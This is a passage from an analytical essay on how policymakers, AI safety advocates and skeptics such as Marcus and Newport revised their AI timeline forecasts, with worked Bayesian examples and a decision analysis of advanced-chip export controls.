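Later evidence was better but mixed. In August 2025 Transformer relayed reports that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into trouble and gone back to Nvidia's. This suggests that access to American chips still mattered. But Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the leaders since then, which slightly supports opponents of the controls. The US also loosened the controls during that time, so neither side can know from the past two years how far behind China would be if they had stayed in place.

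Doshi did better than either group he described. He thought it was too early to conclude that the controls should be weakened, and said the full facts might show they should be strengthened. Because he said which facts were missing, readers can hold him to account once those facts are known.

### Safety advocates

People who worry about advanced AI had as much reason to interpret GPT-5 selectively as Sacks did. Transformer already held the view that AI was advancing quickly, and it told readers not to see the launch as evidence of a slowdown. It would almost certainly have treated a huge leap as a reason for urgency. But independent evidence supported its conclusion, since GPT-5's time horizon was close to the long-run trend. The same issue reported METR's finding that automated scoring may overstate how useful AI is in real work, which weakened Transformer's case.

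After METR's study of Anthropic, many people in AI safety moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and noted that some had posted about feeling physically ill at the results. He also pointed to news that should have moved their forecasts later. Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, had released models that rivaled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's data on how far AI had automated its research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI-assisted research were already deciding the race, Google should not have caught up so easily with less of it.

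A large difference between upward and downward revisions isn't enough to show bias. The earlier forecaster, for example, gave a 10% chance to a rival view in which AI contributes more to research. A large speedup was 40% likely on that view and 4% likely on the main one, or 7.6% likely overall.

| Result | Chance of this result | Belief in the rival view afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large speedup | 7.6% | 53% | Up 43 points |
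| No large speedup | 92.4% | 6.5% | Down 3.5 points |

An onlooker would see this person react strongly to one result and barely react to the other, though both responses are correct. But the forecaster still has to make the small reductions. Three such quiet results in a row, if independent, should lower the forecast from 10% to below 3%. Someone who ignores each quiet period and then sharply raises their forecast after the first alarming report is biased in the way Tadepalli suspects.

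By this standard, some of the best-known forecasters do fairly well. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later during 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario and reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. At that rate, the takeoff they had set in 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in. Greenblatt's two revisions were about equal in size. After GPT-5 he divided his odds of full automation by 1.9, and in 2026 he reversed course and multiplied them by 2.0.

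These forecasters publish their reasoning and have reputations for accuracy to protect, so they may be better than the people Tadepalli saw posting. Social media also exaggerates the pattern, because people whose forecasts haven't moved have little to post. Some of the movement was overdue. Mowshowitz complained that people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. A late correction looks the same as an overreaction to the latest report, even if the new forecast is right.

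It also isn't obvious which way motivation would push safety forecasters. People who feel ill at the thought of superintelligence in 2027 have a strong reason not to believe in it, but they may also have careers, friends and earlier warnings that a short timeline would vindicate. The stronger test will be how forecasters respond to evidence, such as Naam's, that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. If later data confirm this and they don't change their predicted dates, Tadepalli will have been right about them.

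### People who declared a plateau

Gary Marcus was a skeptic long before GPT-5. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a February 2025 column arguing that "pure scaling", or simply making models bigger, had failed to produce AGI. He therefore deserved some credit for broadly predicting GPT-5's result.

Marcus also claimed vindication when a product did well. According to YesPress, in 2026 he called Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the language model, and said it proved him right because it combines a language model with older symbolic methods. He had recommended such combinations for years, so this claim is also partly fair. Claude Code's success would support his view of how AGI might be built, but if the method he favored has arrived and works well, he has less reason to think AGI is far away. He would therefore have to revise some of his views even if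 he counts both a weak GPT-5 and a strong Claude Code as wins.

There is little sign that Marcus has revised his views much. At the end of 2025 he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as correct, citing GPT-5's shortcomings and the unreliability of AI agents. By November 2026 he was putting more weight on AI companies' finances. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that training was too expensive and competition too fierce for these companies to make much profit. He allowed that the technology might be improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment. He had made the financial argument since 2023, so he didn't invent it to escape the evidence. But it doesn't support the claim that progress had stalled, because an industry can improve its product quickly while losing money.

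Cal Newport has changed his view about as little. After GPT-5, he said that it was not the promised transformative technology. At the start of 2026, his *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* argued that agents had not performed as promised outside programming. One example was an agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. This claim was narrower and better supported than a claim that AI had stopped improving. In June 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) praised his latest article, a critical response to Anthropic's report on AI that builds its own successors. The strongest evidence against him, METR's study of Anthropic, did not appear until five months later.

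Most of the public reversals came from people who were not policymakers. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) described experts who now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued in 2025 that AGI was not right around the corner, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel had named the obstacles that made him doubtful but had not declared that progress was over. He may have found it easier to change his mind because he had less to retract.

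### When a new forecast should change a policy

Even a policymaker with unbiased beliefs would ignore most launches, because a forecast should change a policy only when it has changed enough to make another choice better.

Suppose a government has to decide whether its companies can sell advanced chips to a rival country this year. The sales would earn $5 billion. If very powerful AI arrives within five years, the rival's extra chips will do $25 billion of harm, and if it doesn't, they will do none. If p is the probability of such an early arrival, selling is worth, in billions of dollars,

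5 − 25p

This is positive when p is below 20%, so the government should sell only below that point. The table shows how two pieces of evidence affect governments that start with different values of p. The weak evidence has a Bayes factor of 1.3 against early arrival, the same strength as GPT-5's result against the faster trend. The strong evidence has a factor of 3 in favor of early arrival, like METR's study of Anthropic.

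| Evidence | Chance before | Chance after | Best choice before | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, against | 30% | 25% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Weak, against | 22% | 18% | Refuse | Sell |
| Strong, in favor | 15% | 35% | Sell | Refuse |
| Strong, in favor | 40% | 67% | Refuse | Refuse |

The strong evidence moves the last government's estimate by 27 points but shouldn't change anything it does, while the weak evidence moves the second government's estimate by only four points and reverses its decision. But the second government was almost indifferent between its options, so it would lose little by choosing wrong. The same is true of any decision that a small update can reverse.

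### Steps that are hard to undo

The calculation changes if the government can wait and learn. Chips can't be recalled after a sale, but a government can lift a ban. Suppose it could pause sales for a year, after which new evidence would settle whether powerful AI was coming soon. Most customers would still buy a year later, so the pause would cost only $1 billion of the $5 billion. The government would then sell if AI was not coming soon, earning $4 billion, and otherwise refuse. Waiting is worth

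4 × (1 − p)

At a probability of 15%, selling now is worth $1.25 billion and waiting is worth $3.4 billion. Selling now is better only if the probability is below about 5%, compared with 20% when the choice was final. A forecast can therefore justify a government pausing something even if it would not justify a permanent ban.

This assumes the pause is as reversible as it looks. If customers switched to another supplier and the delay cost $4 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold would rise to about 17%. It would also rise, to at most 20%, if another year brought only ambiguous evidence.

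The case of Nvidia's H20 chip shows that both waiting and acting can have effects that are hard to reverse. While American officials deliberated in the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth of the chips in case of a ban, according to a report cited by Feng and Allyn. No later decision could recover those chips. The government lifted its restrictions within about three months, but by then Nvidia had announced charges of $5.5 billion, and by August Chinese authorities were reportedly discouraging companies from using the H20.

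Institutions are also slow to rebuild. Feng and Allyn reported that the H20 rules were delayed partly because the office that writes export controls was short-staffed after cuts and the departure of its most senior expert. A government that needs a year to act has to start at a lower probability of AGI being near than one that needs a month. Hiring people who can test models, or requiring companies to report how they use their computing power, costs little and is useful on almost any timeline. Webster's options for a government sure that AGI is imminent include canceling a fighter aircraft to pay for an AI program, which would be very hard to undo if the forecast slipped by ten years.

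Mowshowitz argued that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. A government can avoid both problems by taking the cheap steps now and writing down the probability at which it would take each expensive one. If it publishes those probabilities before the next launch, officials will find it harder to use the launch to justify what they already planned to do.
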